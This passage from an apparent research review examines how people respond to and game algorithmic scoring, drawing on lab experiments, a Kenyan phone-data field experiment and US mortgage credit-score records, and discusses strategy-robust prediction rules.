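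In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. They rated statements about their approach on a scale from 1 to 7. Those facing an AI rated analytical statements 6.00 on average, compared with 5.59 for those facing a human. They rated intuitive statements lower, at 4.20 compared with 4.82 for those facing a human. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

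| Participants | What they did | Effect of an AI assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 278 freelancers on the platform Upwork | Rated themselves in a real job application | d = 0.25 |
| 513 people online | Imagined a college application | d = 0.44 (analytical), −0.43 (intuitive) |
| 1,166 people, from a sample representative of the US | Imagined a job application | d = 0.30 |
| 1,138 people, tested twice at least four days apart | Described how they approach tasks | d = 0.26 between people, 0.41 within the same person |
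| 1,789 people | Ranked eight attributes to enter a real research pool | Median rank total of 16 instead of 18 |

Four of the eight attributes in the ranking task were analytical. The sum of their ranks could range from 10, if all four came first, to 26, if all four came last, and an even mix gives 18. The effect was small (a correlation of 0.11), but the answer had real consequences. The Upwork result is less certain because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment there.

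Some people in the two-stage study first described themselves without any assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 under a human assessor and 5.85 under an AI. People described themselves as more analytical under a human assessor too, but the shift was more than twice as large under an AI.

Participants assumed, without being told, that an AI would favour analytical people. Goergen and colleagues tested whether this belief caused the shift by trying to change it. In a study of 2,321 people, some had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and this group then ranked the attributes much as people facing a human did. In another study, of 2,370 people, some read that it was wrong to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition, and this group presented themselves as even less analytical than people facing a human. These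 results are strong evidence that the belief matters, although the second instruction came close to telling people what to emphasise.

Participants adapted within minutes, without any feedback or examples of successful applicants. So even if a decision-maker keeps its formula secret, it can get distorted signals as soon as people hear that an AI will judge them. The distortion may not help those people, since an applicant who plays down her intuition harms her chances if the system rewards creativity.

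To see how this might affect hiring, Goergen and colleagues supposed that an employer accepted anyone scoring above 6 on the analytical scale. 27% of all participants would then get the job only if an AI assessed them. The net change is smaller, because some people would get the job only if a human assessed them. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the reported averages and effect sizes imply that about 50% would pass when assessed by an AI and 31% when assessed by a human, a difference of 19 percentage points.

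### Misjudging a rule in plain sight

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, measured how well people responded to a scoring rule they could see. They asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on a college application. An AI would score the relative's résumé and cover letter and, for half of the participants, an interview and a LinkedIn profile. A bar chart showed the true weight of each item. Participants had 10 hours of preparation to divide among the items. Each of the first four hours on an item added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added 1.

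When the items had similar weights, 21 of 27 people found the best plan with two items and 14 of 25 with four. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 found it with two items and 1 of 24 with four. With two unequal items, the best plan was to spend 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the letter, but people spent only about 6 on the résumé. With four, the best plan included 8 hours on the interview and none on the LinkedIn profile, but people spent about 4 hours on the interview, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the profile.

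Ebrahimi and colleagues describe such mistakes with a formula from research on how people judge probabilities. With two items, a person sees the résumé's weight p as

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ),

and the letter's weight as the remainder, 1 − w(p). A γ below 1 makes large weights look smaller and small ones look larger. Suppose the résumé has a weight of 0.75 and the letter 0.25. With γ = 0.6, these look like 0.62 and 0.38. After four hours on the résumé, a fifth would add 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.9 points to the overall score, while an hour on the letter would add 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. But with the distorted weights the letter seems to add more, so she switches too early. She ends up spending 6 hours on the résumé and 4 on the letter, close to what participants did on average. Her overall score rises by 23.75 points instead of 25, so putting a fifth of her time in the wrong place loses only 5% of the possible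 gain. That could still leave her just short of a threshold.

Such mistakes can help or hurt the decision-maker, depending on who makes them. In the threshold example, people who try to reach the threshold but fall short have the same effect on accuracy as people who don't respond at all. If the threshold is 6, these people are unqualified, so their mistakes prevent false approvals. But the people who fall short of the strategy-robust threshold of 8 are qualified, so their mistakes cause false refusals, and the rule works only if qualified applicants are able to game it.

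Ebrahimi and colleagues derive general conditions for both outcomes. People in their model make other mistakes besides falling short. Some do nothing because they wrongly think they already qualify or have no chance. Others make an effort they didn't need to make, or one that could never have been enough. In one example, a decision-maker that adjusts its rule for these biases still does worse than it would with fully rational subjects.

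### Deferring to the prediction

People may also pass up an easy gain because they think an algorithm already knows what they will do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 people and a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Her choice can't change what is in the boxes, so taking both always pays $1 more.

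In the largest of the four studies, with 601 people, 42–45% took only box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when they thought a random process had filled the box. No AI had actually made a prediction. Across the first two studies, belief in a prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Taking only box B may be reasonable, since some philosophers argue that people should treat their own choice as evidence of what a good predictor foresaw. But that choice would have reduced average earnings by 10.7% if the AI had always predicted that people would take one box, and by 42.9% if it had always predicted two.

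A third study used imagined situations, including a job interview and an application on a freelancing site. People gave up the sure gain in 27% of cases with an AI prediction, 37% with a prediction by a human expert, and 11% with no prediction, so the effect isn't specific to AI. This is indirect evidence about gaming, because participants had no signal to manipulate, but it suggests that some people won't try to outwit a system they believe has already predicted their behaviour.

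Telling people their scores can also move their behaviour towards what the scores predict. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) gave people incorrect algorithmic scores and found that their later behaviour moved towards the predictions. For example, a new employee who learns that an algorithm expected her to perform poorly may take that as the standard, or as an excuse. The score would then look more accurate than it was when the employer used it, whereas gaming has the opposite effect. A decision-maker who checks only the score's accuracy could mistake its influence on behaviour for an ability to predict it.

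### Responses over several rounds

Most of these participants made a single decision. In Naito and Shirado's last study, 201 people chose between the boxes five times, with feedback after each round. For one group, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so box B was always empty. The share taking only box B fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the fifth, twice the rate among people in the earlier study who faced a random process. For the other group, the AI always predicted one box, and the share stayed level. People's average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed near 58%. Its actual accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people's choices moved towards its fixed predictions.

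In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) used a longer game about credit. Each participant played a small business owner who could apply to a bank's AI for up to ten loans. An application cost 50 coins, and an approval paid 100. Before applying, a player could pay 5 coins for a 44% chance of rising one credit level. Each rise added 7 percentage points to the chance of approval.

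In the first of three studies, 368 people tried to raise their level about four times and applied six to seven times, on average. These numbers hardly changed when the AI approved one group 20 percentage points more often than the other, although players in the disfavoured group rated the AI as less fair. Two further studies, with 713 and 416 people, also found no effect of unfairness on behaviour.

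Many players seem to have applied too often. At the lowest level, the unbiased AI approved 15% of applications, so players lost an average of 35 coins per application. Even ten attempts to move up would typically have raised the approval rate only to about 46%, and a player needed 50% to break even. Someone at that level would have done best to stop after the compulsory first application. But players applied only about 0.2 fewer times for each level lower they started, or fewer than two times across the whole range. A model that assumed best responses would have predicted a much larger difference. Players may not have cared much about the losses, since 35 coins were worth 14 cents.

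*Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2024) studied how a score affected 148 people in a Munich laboratory over about 20 rounds. In each round, one player could send up to 10 units to another, who received double that amount and chose how much to return. Returning 75% left both with equal earnings. If receivers returned less, their score could fall from A towards E, and senders could check this score before deciding how much to send.

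| Version | Share returned | Average amount sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No score, only reminders to be fair | 52% | 6.4 |
| Letter grade only | 59% | 6.4 |
| Letter grade and the numerical score behind it | 67% | 7.9 |

Players behaved better when they were given more information about the score. The score measured the behaviour it was meant to encourage, so players could raise it only by treating others better and had no way to game it. Although the result seems to contradict the argument that secrecy protects a score, it supports disclosing a faithful proxy, such as a record of past repayment, much more than a loose one, such as account activity.

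Disclosure also put people with low scores at a greater disadvantage. Senders gave partners with a C about 6.7 units less than partners with an A in the version with numerical scores, compared with 3.5 units less in the letter-only version. Loefflad and colleagues also found that trust changed little from round to round after they allowed for the partner's standing and the sender's earlier experiences. The amount sent rose by 0.04 units a round in the letter-only version and showed no reliable trend in the version with numerical scores.

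In everyday life, people also seem to manage what algorithms learn about them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen (2024) built a music player to study how listeners respond to information about its recommendations. Nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour to real recommendation systems. Some ignored things they liked so that the system wouldn't show them too much of the same.

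### Small stakes and short exposure

The stakes in these experiments were small. Players in Gemalmaz and Yin's loan game could earn at most $4.40 on top of the basic payment, and participants in the college application study received an hourly wage for a survey that took about five and a half minutes. Smaller rewards should lead to less gaming. But in many cases gaming also took almost no effort, because a person can describe herself as analytical by clicking a different number, whereas changing her phone or payment records requires keeping up the new behaviour for weeks. These differences work in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether the experiments overstate or understate how much people would game a real score.

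The experiments are also too short to show how knowledge of a weakness spreads. Participants had no time to swap tips with friends or look for advice online, and nobody retrained a model on their responses. The experiments are therefore most informative about people's first reaction to a score. They can't show how much accuracy is lost in lending or fraud detection, because none used a real credit or fraud model and nobody had to repay a loan.

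### Replacing the rational best response

Some researchers have tried to make the behaviour in their models more realistic. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) lists noisy learning and imitation among the alternatives to assuming that people choose their best response, but notes that most models still have people respond only once.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, use prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. A subject chooses the change in her features that maximises

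U = w(p)(1 − r)^α − κw(1 − p)r^β − κλc^β.

Here p is her chance of acceptance after the change, c is the manipulation cost, and λ sets how much that cost matters. The model adds three biases:

- Reference points: r is her rough expectation of acceptance, from 0 to 1. If she already expects to get in, acceptance feels like a small gain and refusal like a large loss.
- Loss aversion: κ is set at 2.25, so effort and refusal weigh more than twice as heavily as an equal gain.
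- Distorted probabilities: w makes small chances look larger and large ones smaller. With the paper's default setting, a 5% chance feels like 11% and an 80% chance feels like 68%.

The exponents α and β, both below 1, make each further unit of gain or loss matter less.

If people game less than the decision-maker expects, its rule will be too strict, an error Lv and colleagues call over-defence. In the threshold example, if people gave effort 2.25 times its actual weight and had no other bias, they would raise their scores by at most 0.9 points instead of two. A threshold of 8 would then refuse qualified people whose original scores were between 6 and 7.1, making 11% of decisions wrong. The best threshold would be about 6.9. The opposite error, under-defence, occurs when people game more than expected, for example because they overrate a small chance of success.

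In a test on credit data with simulated subjects, a classifier designed for rational subjects was right 76.1% of the time when the subjects were rational and 69.5% when they were biased. A classifier trained to expect the biases was right 82.4% of the time with biased subjects. It was also slightly more accurate than the first classifier with rational subjects, though on census records it was about three percentage points less accurate with them. The simulated subjects had the same kinds of bias that the second classifier was designed for, so the size of its advantage in practice depends on whether real applicants share those biases.

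Lv and colleagues propose estimating the biases from records of people's features before and after they respond to a score. An ordinary lender would have trouble doing this, because its customers' behaviour also changes from month to month for many other reasons.

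## A field experiment with phone data in Kenya

The experiments in the last section show people adapting to scores, but none recorded how people use their phones when money depends on it. Björkegren and colleagues studied this in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. They built an app that scored people on their phone use, paid them according to the score, and told some of them how the score worked. This let them measure manipulation costs, which the models in earlier sections assume, and test a strategy-robust rule on people who could respond to it. They know of no earlier study that had done this with real people.

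### An app that paid people for how they used their phones

The app imitated lending apps common in Kenya. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people who appeared to have a particular characteristic, such as a high income. Their partner, the Busara Center in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. Participants answered a survey, took a short reasoning test and installed the app, which ran in the background and recorded when they called or texted, which apps they used, the battery level and roughly where the phone was. The researchers turned these records into more than 1,000 behavioural signals.

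Each Wednesday at noon, the app invited participants to accept a challenge, which they saw only after accepting it. The challenge ended at 1 p.m. the following Tuesday, and Busara sent out the earnings by mobile money within a day. A computer assigned the challenges at random, person by person and week by week. There were three types:

- Control challenges paid a flat amount, however people used their phones.
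- Single-behaviour challenges paid for one kind of action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent after 6 p.m. A shilling was then worth about one US cent.
- Complex challenges paid up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app "guessed" from someone's phone use that she had a high income, for example, or had done well on the reasoning test.

The first 19 weeks used control and single-behaviour challenges, and the last eight used complex ones. In a complex challenge, the "guess" was a linear score based on at most three signals, and the payment rose smoothly with the score. Some participants faced a standard rule, fitted with LASSO to behaviour from the control weeks, and others faced a strategy-robust one.

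The researchers also randomised whether people could see the rule. With a hidden rule, participants learned only what the app was guessing and how much they could earn. With a revealed rule, they got the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders. In one example from Björkegren and colleagues, the formula started at 200 shillings and added 5 for every 10 calls a person made. It subtracted 1 shilling for every 10 texts she sent, and another for every 10 texts she sent or received in the evening. Once people had seen a revealed rule for a target such as income, they never got a hidden rule for that target later.

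### Inferring costs from random payments

Manipulation costs are hard to observe directly because they include time and bother as well as airtime, so the researchers inferred them from how far people shifted their behaviour for a given payment.

Suppose a woman would naturally make x₀ calls in a week. In the model, making x calls instead costs her ½c(x − x₀)², so each extra call is harder to fit in than the one before, and a higher c makes them all harder. If the app pays β per call, she keeps adding calls until the next one costs her as much as it pays. The cost of the next call is c(x − x₀), so she stops when this equals β, which gives

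x = x₀ + β/c.

Doubling the payment doubles the shift. Her extra calls earn her β²/c, but the effort of making them offsets half of that gain, as it does for everyone who games the system in this model.

With several signals, x₀, x and β become lists of numbers and c becomes a table, C. Its diagonal holds the cost of shifting each signal, and the other entries show whether shifting one signal makes another easier or harder to shift. The same reasoning then gives

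x = x₀ + C⁻¹β,

where multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, takes the place of dividing by c. This is a version of Frankel and Kartik's formula for many signals, with the inverse of the cost in place of their m. Here too, each person has her own gaming ability, which multiplies her shift.

The control weeks show people's natural behaviour, x₀, and the single-behaviour weeks show how far they move away from it. The payment per action varied at random, from a penalty to a reward four times as large. People offered 8 cents per action were therefore similar, on average, to people offered 1 cent, and a payday or a public holiday affected both groups alike, so the difference in their behaviour reveals c. Someone who repeatedly shifts further than expected for the payment gets a higher estimate of gaming ability.

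Björkegren and colleagues checked parts of this model against the data. Behaviour shifted roughly in proportion to the payments, as the formula implies, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another: participants paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them. But about 95% of these side effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the researchers set them all to zero and estimated one cost for each signal.

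### Which signals people could shift

Björkegren and colleagues list costs for 64 behaviours. The table converts some of these costs into the changes in behaviour that the formula predicts if the app pays one cent per unit for a week.

| Signal | Estimated cost c | Extra units per week at one cent each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
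| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people called during working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Times the phone is plugged in to charge | 9.39 | 0.11 |
| Days using a WhatsApp-related app | 35.4 | 0.03 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | None |

Texts were much easier to shift than calls, probably because they are cheap to send. Outgoing calls were easier to shift than incoming ones, which depend on other people, but for texts the difference was small. Simple counts were easier to shift than measures of how much a behaviour varied from day to day. For the behaviours that seemed hardest to shift, the researchers detected no response, partly because their method shrinks weak responses towards zero.

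A signal's accuracy is a poor guide to how hard it is to manipulate. Average battery level, for example, was among the best predictors of income or reasoning scores, and was also easy to manipulate. So a lender that picks signals only for their accuracy on past data can easily pick ones that become less accurate once people start manipulating them.

People also differed in their ability to game. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found shifting a signal twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who rated their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only about 9%, so most of the variation came from unexplained differences that a lender couldn't see. Researchers who model fairness often assume that gaming is a fixed number of times harder for one group than for another. The experiment provides little support for any particular number, because its final estimates separate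 people only by technical skill and not by income, sex or education.

The signals that were easiest to shift were also the ones on which people's responses differed most. If the app pays one cent per action, a person with twice the typical ability increases their texts by 29 more than a typical person does, but their calls by only two more. A heavy weight on texts therefore adds more noise to the score than the same weight on calls.

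The twofold difference in ability is less certain than the ranking of signals. An unusually busy week can look like a talent for gaming, so the researchers shrank their estimates of each person's ability towards the average. When they first chose how much to shrink the estimates, they had no data on complex rules, and they picked a setting that made the strategy-robust rules differ meaningfully from the standard ones. They later compared this setting with early results and kept it in all but one week.

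### Training a rule on the behaviour it will cause

Ordinary regression chooses a constant α and weights β to minimise the average of

[y − α − βx₀]²,

where y is the payment a person should get and x₀ is her natural behaviour. The strategy-robust estimator replaces natural behaviour with the behaviour that the rule itself will produce:

[y − α − β(x₀ + C⁻¹β)]².

The weights now appear twice because they determine both how the rule scores a signal and how far people shift it. The computer can evaluate any candidate rule in three steps.

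1. It calculates how far each person in the training data would shift her signals under the candidate's weights. Nobody knows a new person's gaming ability, so it repeats this for several abilities drawn from the estimated spread.
2. It applies the rule to the shifted signals and compares the resulting payments with the correct ones.
3. It averages the squared errors.

The estimator picks the candidate with the lowest average. As in the experiment's standard rules, an added penalty keeps the number of signals small.

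As in Frankel and Kartik's model, a lower weight is worthwhile only because people differ in gaming ability. When the researchers removed unexplained differences in ability from their model, its predictions of how revealed rules would perform were no better than those made by assuming that nobody would change their behaviour.

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the two rules for guessing income both rewarded calling and penalised texting.

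| Signal | Standard weight, cents per action | Strategy-robust weight | Manipulation cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls made | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Texts sent | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | 0.07 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.12 | 0.057 |

The strategy-robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls. It puts almost three quarters less weight on texts sent, drops texts received, and adds evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

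According to the cost estimates, a typical person would gain only about 5 cents by responding to the standard income rule. The model nevertheless predicted that revealing the rule would raise the typical error from $3.57 to $3.70. Adding 5 cents to everyone's payment would barely change the error, so nearly all of the predicted increase must come from a few people with a much higher estimated ability to game the rule. Those extreme estimates are also the most likely to reflect unusual weeks rather than real ability.

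### What happened when people saw the rule

The researchers measured error as the square root of the average squared gap between what the app paid each person and what it should have paid. The correct payments ranged from $0 to $10. For example, a high earner should have received close to $10 for the income challenge, however she used her phone that week. The results below combine eight targets, including income, reasoning scores, marital status and technical skills.

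| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control weeks, nobody responding | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule revealed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Rule revealed, as the model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). When the strategy-robust rule was revealed, its error was only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). The strategy-robust rule performed about 11% worse when revealed than when hidden.

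Among revealed rules, the strategy-robust ones had 11% lower error than the standard ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the error was 5% lower, but this comparison used only 90 weekly results for one rule and 74 for the other, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). An early draft of the paper was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). The later title, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, fits these results better because people could still game the improved rule.

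The direction of people's responses supports the idea that they were gaming the rule. When they could see the rule, 75.4% of the estimated shifts in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when it was hidden, which is worse than random guessing. In the income challenge, for example, people who couldn't see the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Like the participants in Goergen and colleagues' studies, they may have acted on a theory of what the algorithm rewarded. Even when the rule was revealed, most of the shifts were too small or too variable to be statistically significant individually, so the percentages are better evidence of a general tendency than of any particular response.

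People gamed the standard rules much less than the model predicted. Revealing these rules was supposed to more than double their error, to $7.78, but it was $4.64. One reason may be that the researchers estimated how hard it is to change each behaviour mostly by rewarding people for doing more of something, while rules like the income rule also reward people for texting less. Nobody can send fewer than zero texts, and participants also seemed to respond less to penalties. The model was better at ranking the revealed rules by accuracy. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding combinations of weights that are prone to gaming, which doesn't require precise estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change.

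In the threshold example, the strategy-robust rule did badly if few people responded. The Kenyan rules lost much less accuracy in that situation. In control weeks, when nobody had a reason to respond, the strategy-robust rules had an error only 8 cents higher than the standard ones. When the rules were revealed, their error was 51 cents lower. On these figures, a decision-maker would do better with the strategy-robust rule if the chance of its rule becoming known was more than about one in eight.

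### How secure the 23% is

Some participants in complex challenges had earlier been paid for one of the same behaviours, so the researchers were partly testing their cost estimates on the same people they had used to make them. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the comparison without these cases. When the rules were revealed, the strategy-robust ones still had a lower error than the standard ones ($4.11 compared with $4.68). But the standard rules now had a higher error when hidden ($5.12) than when revealed. The hidden figure has a standard error of 45 cents, so the reversal may well be noise. Still, it makes the 23% cost of transparency look less reliable than the advantage of revealed strategy-robust rules over revealed standard ones.

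The choice of targets probably also increased the measured differences. The trial's registered plan, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Bjorkegren and Blumenstock, 2019), lists among its main questions whether transparent rules are easier to game. The researchers later added a preference for targets where the standard and strategy-robust rules differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this favours targets sensitive to manipulation. It was a sensible way to stress-test the method, but the average gain for a target chosen at random would probably be smaller.

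Most of the other departures from the plan seem less important. A larger budget paid for more participants, higher rewards and extra weeks. The researchers found mistakes in their cost calculations when some rules were already in use, but they estimate that the median strategy-robust rule still achieved 90% of the improvement a corrected one would have. They also excluded a week when the data server failed.

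### Weak signals to begin with

Phone use predicted the participants' characteristics poorly even before anyone gamed it. In Björkegren and colleagues' regressions, ten signals together explained 2.6% of the variation in income (an R² of 0.026) and 2.7% of the variation in reasoning scores. For income, using the signals reduces the typical error by about 1.3% compared with paying everyone the same average amount. The researchers attribute the weak predictions to a small sample of fairly similar people, each observed for a short time.

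A rule whose error rises by 23% predicts worse than ignoring the signals altogether, unless the signals explained at least a third of the variation to start with. For a 9.3% increase, the cutoff is about 16%. Some of the eight targets, such as the number of texts a person sent in her first week, were probably easier to predict than income, but the rules for income and reasoning scores had almost no accuracy to begin with. CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a project page from a development economics centre at Columbia University, calls the trade-off between transparency and performance small in this setting. That is fair if we compare the loss with the total error, but much less fair if we compare it with the information the signals provided.

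The percentages therefore don't apply directly to credit scores. A lender with better signals has more accuracy to lose, but its score could remain useful after a similar rise in error. Lenders also judge scores by how well the scores rank borrowers or by how many loans go bad, and neither measure changes in proportion to the average squared error of a payment.

### Cheaper substitutes for measured costs

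Few lenders would spend 19 weeks paying customers to change their phone habits, so Björkegren and colleagues looked at simpler methods. They asked 171 people, including 13 with relevant expertise, to predict how much Kenyans would change various behaviours if paid. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. For example, respondents thought texts and calls were about equally hard to change, but texts were more than ten times easier.

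The researchers then used their model to simulate how revealed rules based on these guesses would perform. They also simulated the common-sense approach of dropping the signals that are easiest to game. The standard rules in these simulations are slightly updated versions of those in the experiment.

| Rule | Simulated error for income | Simulated error for reasoning scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard LASSO | $3.88 | $4.99 |
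| LASSO without the easier half of the signals | $3.60 | $4.99 |
| Strategy-robust, with guessed costs | $3.64 | $4.99 |
| Strategy-robust, with measured costs | $3.59 | $4.98 |

For income, using guessed costs gave about four fifths of the improvement from using measured costs, and dropping the half of the signals that were easier to manipulate gave nearly all of it. This agrees with the spam experiment of Hardt and colleagues, where a strategy-robust method still worked with the wrong costs. But the researchers used their measured costs to decide which signals to drop, and a lender relying on intuition might drop the wrong ones. For reasoning scores, no method made much difference. About half of the participants should have received $10 and the rest nothing, so paying everyone $5 would have given an error of about $5.

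These simulations also rely on the model that overestimated how much people would game the standard rules. The gains in the income column are therefore probably too large, although the comparison between methods may still hold.

### What one-week challenges reveal about speed

Participants had about six days to respond to each challenge, and when they could see the formula, they mostly changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction. People can therefore start to change how they text and call less than a week after learning that it affects their score. A lender that retrains its model every month, as one large Kenyan bank does for its existing customers, would have distorted data for most of the first month.

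The researchers removed what is probably the slowest step, finding out the rule. People facing a hidden rule had little chance to work it out, because they usually got a different challenge the next week. A borrower, by contrast, may deal with the same lender for months, watch her limit rise or fall and compare notes with friends. In a Bloomberg story that Björkegren and colleagues cite, a fraudster studied a lender's approvals for several months before exploiting them. The experiment measures how people behave with almost no information and with nearly complete information, but not how long it takes them to get from one to the other.

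Participants were also unusually well prepared. By the time of the complex challenges, many had spent weeks changing their phone habits for money, and a calculator showed them what each change would earn. First-time borrowers who heard a rumour about a score would probably respond more slowly and make more mistakes.

The experiment also measured only how hard it is to change behaviour for a single week. Persuading more people to send texts may be hard within a week but much easier over six months, so the experiment could make some signals look harder to game than they are. It could make others look easier to game than they are, because people might tolerate sending 30 pointless texts a day for one week's payment but not for the six months of records that a lender might examine.

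### From payments to loans

The average weekly payout was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80. But participants kept the money, while borrowers have to repay theirs with interest, so a loan of the same size is usually worth less. Small loans can lead to larger ones, though, and the experiment had no equivalent.

The payment formula also gave people less reason to game than the $10 maximum suggests. Under the revealed income rule described above, ten extra calls earned 5 cents. A loan applicant just below a cutoff might get a whole loan by making the same ten calls.

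The rules were also simpler than most lenders' scores. They used at most three signals, which kept them readable on a small screen but made them easy to game once revealed. A score with 20 signals would be harder to keep track of, and each signal might matter less. A lender that had to explain its decisions would be unlikely to give applicants a calculator. Revealing the rules this way is therefore closer to a worst case for disclosure than to the general explanation a rejected applicant might get.

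The app was guessing fixed characteristics, such as income, that people couldn't change by making more calls, so every change in behaviour was gaming. Some of the behaviour that lenders score can also affect repayment, and the experiment can't show how often a credit score would lead people to improve that behaviour. Participants also had nothing to repay, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who are good at gaming are more or less likely to default.

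## Credit bureau records: scores raised before borrowing

Credit bureaus collect lenders' reports on their customers. Unlike the Kenyan experiment, the bureaus' files cover real loans. They contain millions of borrowers' scores before a loan and missed payments afterwards, over many years. But no one randomly chose which borrowers knew a scoring rule, and the files don't record why a score rose.

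### Crossing a cutoff before buying a home

American mortgage lenders usually offer similar terms to everyone within a band of scores, so a few extra points matter most to people just below the next band. In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which set the standards for much of American mortgage lending, added credit scores to their rules. Their best-known guideline advised against lending to anyone with a score below 620. Lenders could still assess these applicants by hand, but this took about two working days instead of 60 to 90 minutes.

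Hu, Huang and Simonov (2020), in *Credit Score Doctors*, followed 170,624 Americans who bought their first home between 2000 and 2012. They sorted the buyers into three bands by credit score at purchase, and called a buyer a crosser if she had been in a lower band a year earlier. They counted a buyer as delinquent if any of her accounts, including credit cards and car loans, was at least 90 days overdue or in a worse state, such as bankruptcy.

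| Band at purchase | Delinquent within one year: others | Delinquent within one year: crossers | Delinquent within four years: others | Delinquent within four years: crossers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subprime (550–619) | 24.37% | 32.62% | 48.70% | 58.00% |
| Near-prime (620–679) | 7.73% | 10.71% | 24.17% | 32.90% |
| Prime (680–739) | 1.86% | 3.09% | 9.67% | 16.29% |

Crossers did worse in every band. In the subprime band, nearly all the difference appeared within a year, while in the prime band it built up gradually. The pattern continued after the housing boom. Among people who bought between 2008 and 2011, crossers' four-year delinquency rates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher.

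These raw gaps exaggerate the difference, because crossers have often only just entered their band and so tend to have lower scores than the others in it. When Hu, Huang and Simonov compared buyers with the same score at purchase, crossers were only about 2 percentage points more likely to be delinquent within two years, down from raw gaps of 3 to 9 points. The remaining difference still matters to lenders because it means two applicants with the same score can carry different risks.

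The cutoffs also seem to affect when people buy. Crossing into a higher band raised the probability of buying a home in a given quarter by about 2 percentage points, while a rise within a band made no difference. But among people who crossed, those whose scores had risen further were more likely to buy than those who had barely crossed. If each extra point took money or effort, most people would presumably stop just past the cutoff, so this result is evidence against buyers aiming precisely at it.

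### Luck and mean reversion

Scores also rise and fall by chance. Suppose two buyers both score 630 today, but a year ago one scored 630 and the other 580. Part of the second buyer's rise is probably luck, so her score is likely to fall back. That makes her the riskier borrower, even if she didn't know about any cutoff. This tendency of unusual values to return towards normal is called mean reversion, and it could explain why crossers do worse.

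Hu, Huang and Simonov tested this explanation by comparing the effect of a rise in score on crossers and on everyone else. Among crossers, each 100-point rise in the year before purchase was associated with an increase of about 3.9 percentage points in delinquency over the next two years, compared with 0.9 points among the others. For a buyer whose score had risen by the average amount, about 10 points, crossing a cutoff made no detectable difference to delinquency. The extra risk was concentrated among people whose scores had risen sharply into a higher band.

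The researchers argue that mean reversion alone would have affected both groups equally. That is reasonable, but all of the crossers' scores had risen, while many of the others' had fallen. If a large rise predicts higher risk more strongly than a fall predicts lower risk, the two figures would differ even if nobody had gamed their score.

The subprime figures are another reason for caution. The buyers who crossed into that band started below 550, which was not one of the main lending cutoffs. The researchers detected cutoffs mostly at 620 and at steps of 20 points from it. Some of these buyers will have crossed a real cutoff, such as 560. Still, a large gap at a boundary that lenders mostly ignored suggests that part of the pattern would appear without any incentive to cross. A better test would compare people who crossed a real cutoff with people whose scores rose by the same amount past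 a number that lenders didn't use.

Hu, Huang and Simonov ruled out some other explanations more convincingly. A score can jump when an old bankruptcy disappears from a person's file, but the result barely changed when they excluded everyone with a recorded bankruptcy. Crossers also borrowed slightly more relative to the value of their homes. When the researchers adjusted for this in a smaller sample with data on loan size, a gap of 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points remained.

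They also compared places where house prices had been rising at different speeds, reasoning that fast growth gives people more reason to buy quickly. Crossers' extra delinquency was about 1.1 percentage points in the slowest-growing quarter of markets and 1.9 in the fastest. Random movements in scores shouldn't depend on house prices, so this supports the gaming explanation. However, the difference between the markets was only weakly significant, and fast-growing markets may also have attracted more overstretched buyers and less careful lenders.

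### Boosting a score or waiting for a good one

Any crossers who acted strategically could have either boosted their scores without becoming safer borrowers, or waited for a lucky rise and applied before it faded. Only the first is gaming in the sense used here, because a person who times her application does not change her score. In both cases, the lender sees a score that overstates the borrower's creditworthiness.

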